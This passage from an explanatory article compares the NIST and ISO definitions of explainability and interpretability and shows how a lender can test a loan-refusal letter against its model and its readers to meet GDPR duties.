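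NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 defines the words differently. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability is the meaning of its output in the context of the system's designed purpose. The framework associates explainability with how the system made a decision, and interpretability with why. For the loan model, "it compares debt with a limit" would come under explainability, and "you were refused because your debt is high" under interpretability. Tomsett and colleagues would put the second statement under explainability because it gives the cause. A lender that promises "interpretability" in a contract should therefore say which definition it is using.

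### The ISO specification

The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Explainability in this sense depends on the audience, which must be human. The specification has no separate entry for interpretability, but notes that some people use that word for the same property. It does define "intrinsic interpretability", which a model has if its structure or content contains its decision process in an intelligible form, as models with millions of parameters usually don't.

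The "reasons" for a system's decision can mean a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. An explanation can express either. If a model used an applicant's postcode rather than their debt, a letter citing the debt could still count as an explanation because it could be a justification. But it would not give the principles actually applied, which the Court of Justice requires.

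ISO/IEC also allow an explanation for end users to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". Their example is reasonable because several paths from input to output are influential, and the explanation picks the inputs that the user can control. But the specification would not help a lender under the GDPR if the lender named an input with no influence. A good score on what the specification calls "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the decisions an explanation leads to match the system's actual ones, would not help either, because the false income letters would also score well on ordinary applicants.

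### Evidence for one refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant with a low income and debts of €12,000, and no employee reviews the decision. The model's debt limit is €10,000. The lender writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because your debts were €12,000. If they had been €10,000 or less, we would have accepted it."

To test the stated cause, the lender reruns the model that made the decision, changing one input at a time. The model should accept the application if the debts are €10,000 and refuse it if they are €10,001. It should also refuse if the income rises and the debts stay at €12,000. The first two runs check both the cause and the figure in the letter. The third checks that a higher income alone would not have led to acceptance.

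To test understanding, the lender gives the letter to people who resemble its applicants and asks whether paying off €2,000 or taking a second job would have changed the decision. A comparison group gets a refusal without reasons and answers the same question. If 85 of 100 readers of the letter answer correctly, against 45 of 100 in the comparison group, the lender has good evidence that the letter helps such people understand the decision.

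| Evidence or action | Status under EU law |
|---|---|
| Give the reason that the model actually used | The GDPR requires it |
| Write it concisely and in plain language | The GDPR requires it |
| Give the applicant their data and credit profile on request | The GDPR requires it |
| Say what change would have led to acceptance | One way to meet the duty; the Court did not make it compulsory |
| Keep the model version and rerun it with altered data | Good practice |
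| Test the letter on readers | Good practice |
| Give secret details to the authority or court | The GDPR requires it if the lender withholds them as trade secrets |
| Let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the refusal | The GDPR requires it for automated decisions that a contract or consent permits |

The judgment does not require either test. However, the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they handle personal data transparently, and a lender with no record of reruns would struggle to show that its letter was true. The legal case for testing readers is a little weaker, because a judge can read a letter and assess whether it is intelligible. There is still good reason to test readers, because a judge's understanding is a poor guide to a first-time borrower's.

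Even if 85 in 100 readers understand the explanation, this applicant may be one of the 15 who misunderstand it. If the applicant challenges the refusal, the employee handling the challenge can ask what they plan to change, and correct the misunderstanding if they plan to take a second job.
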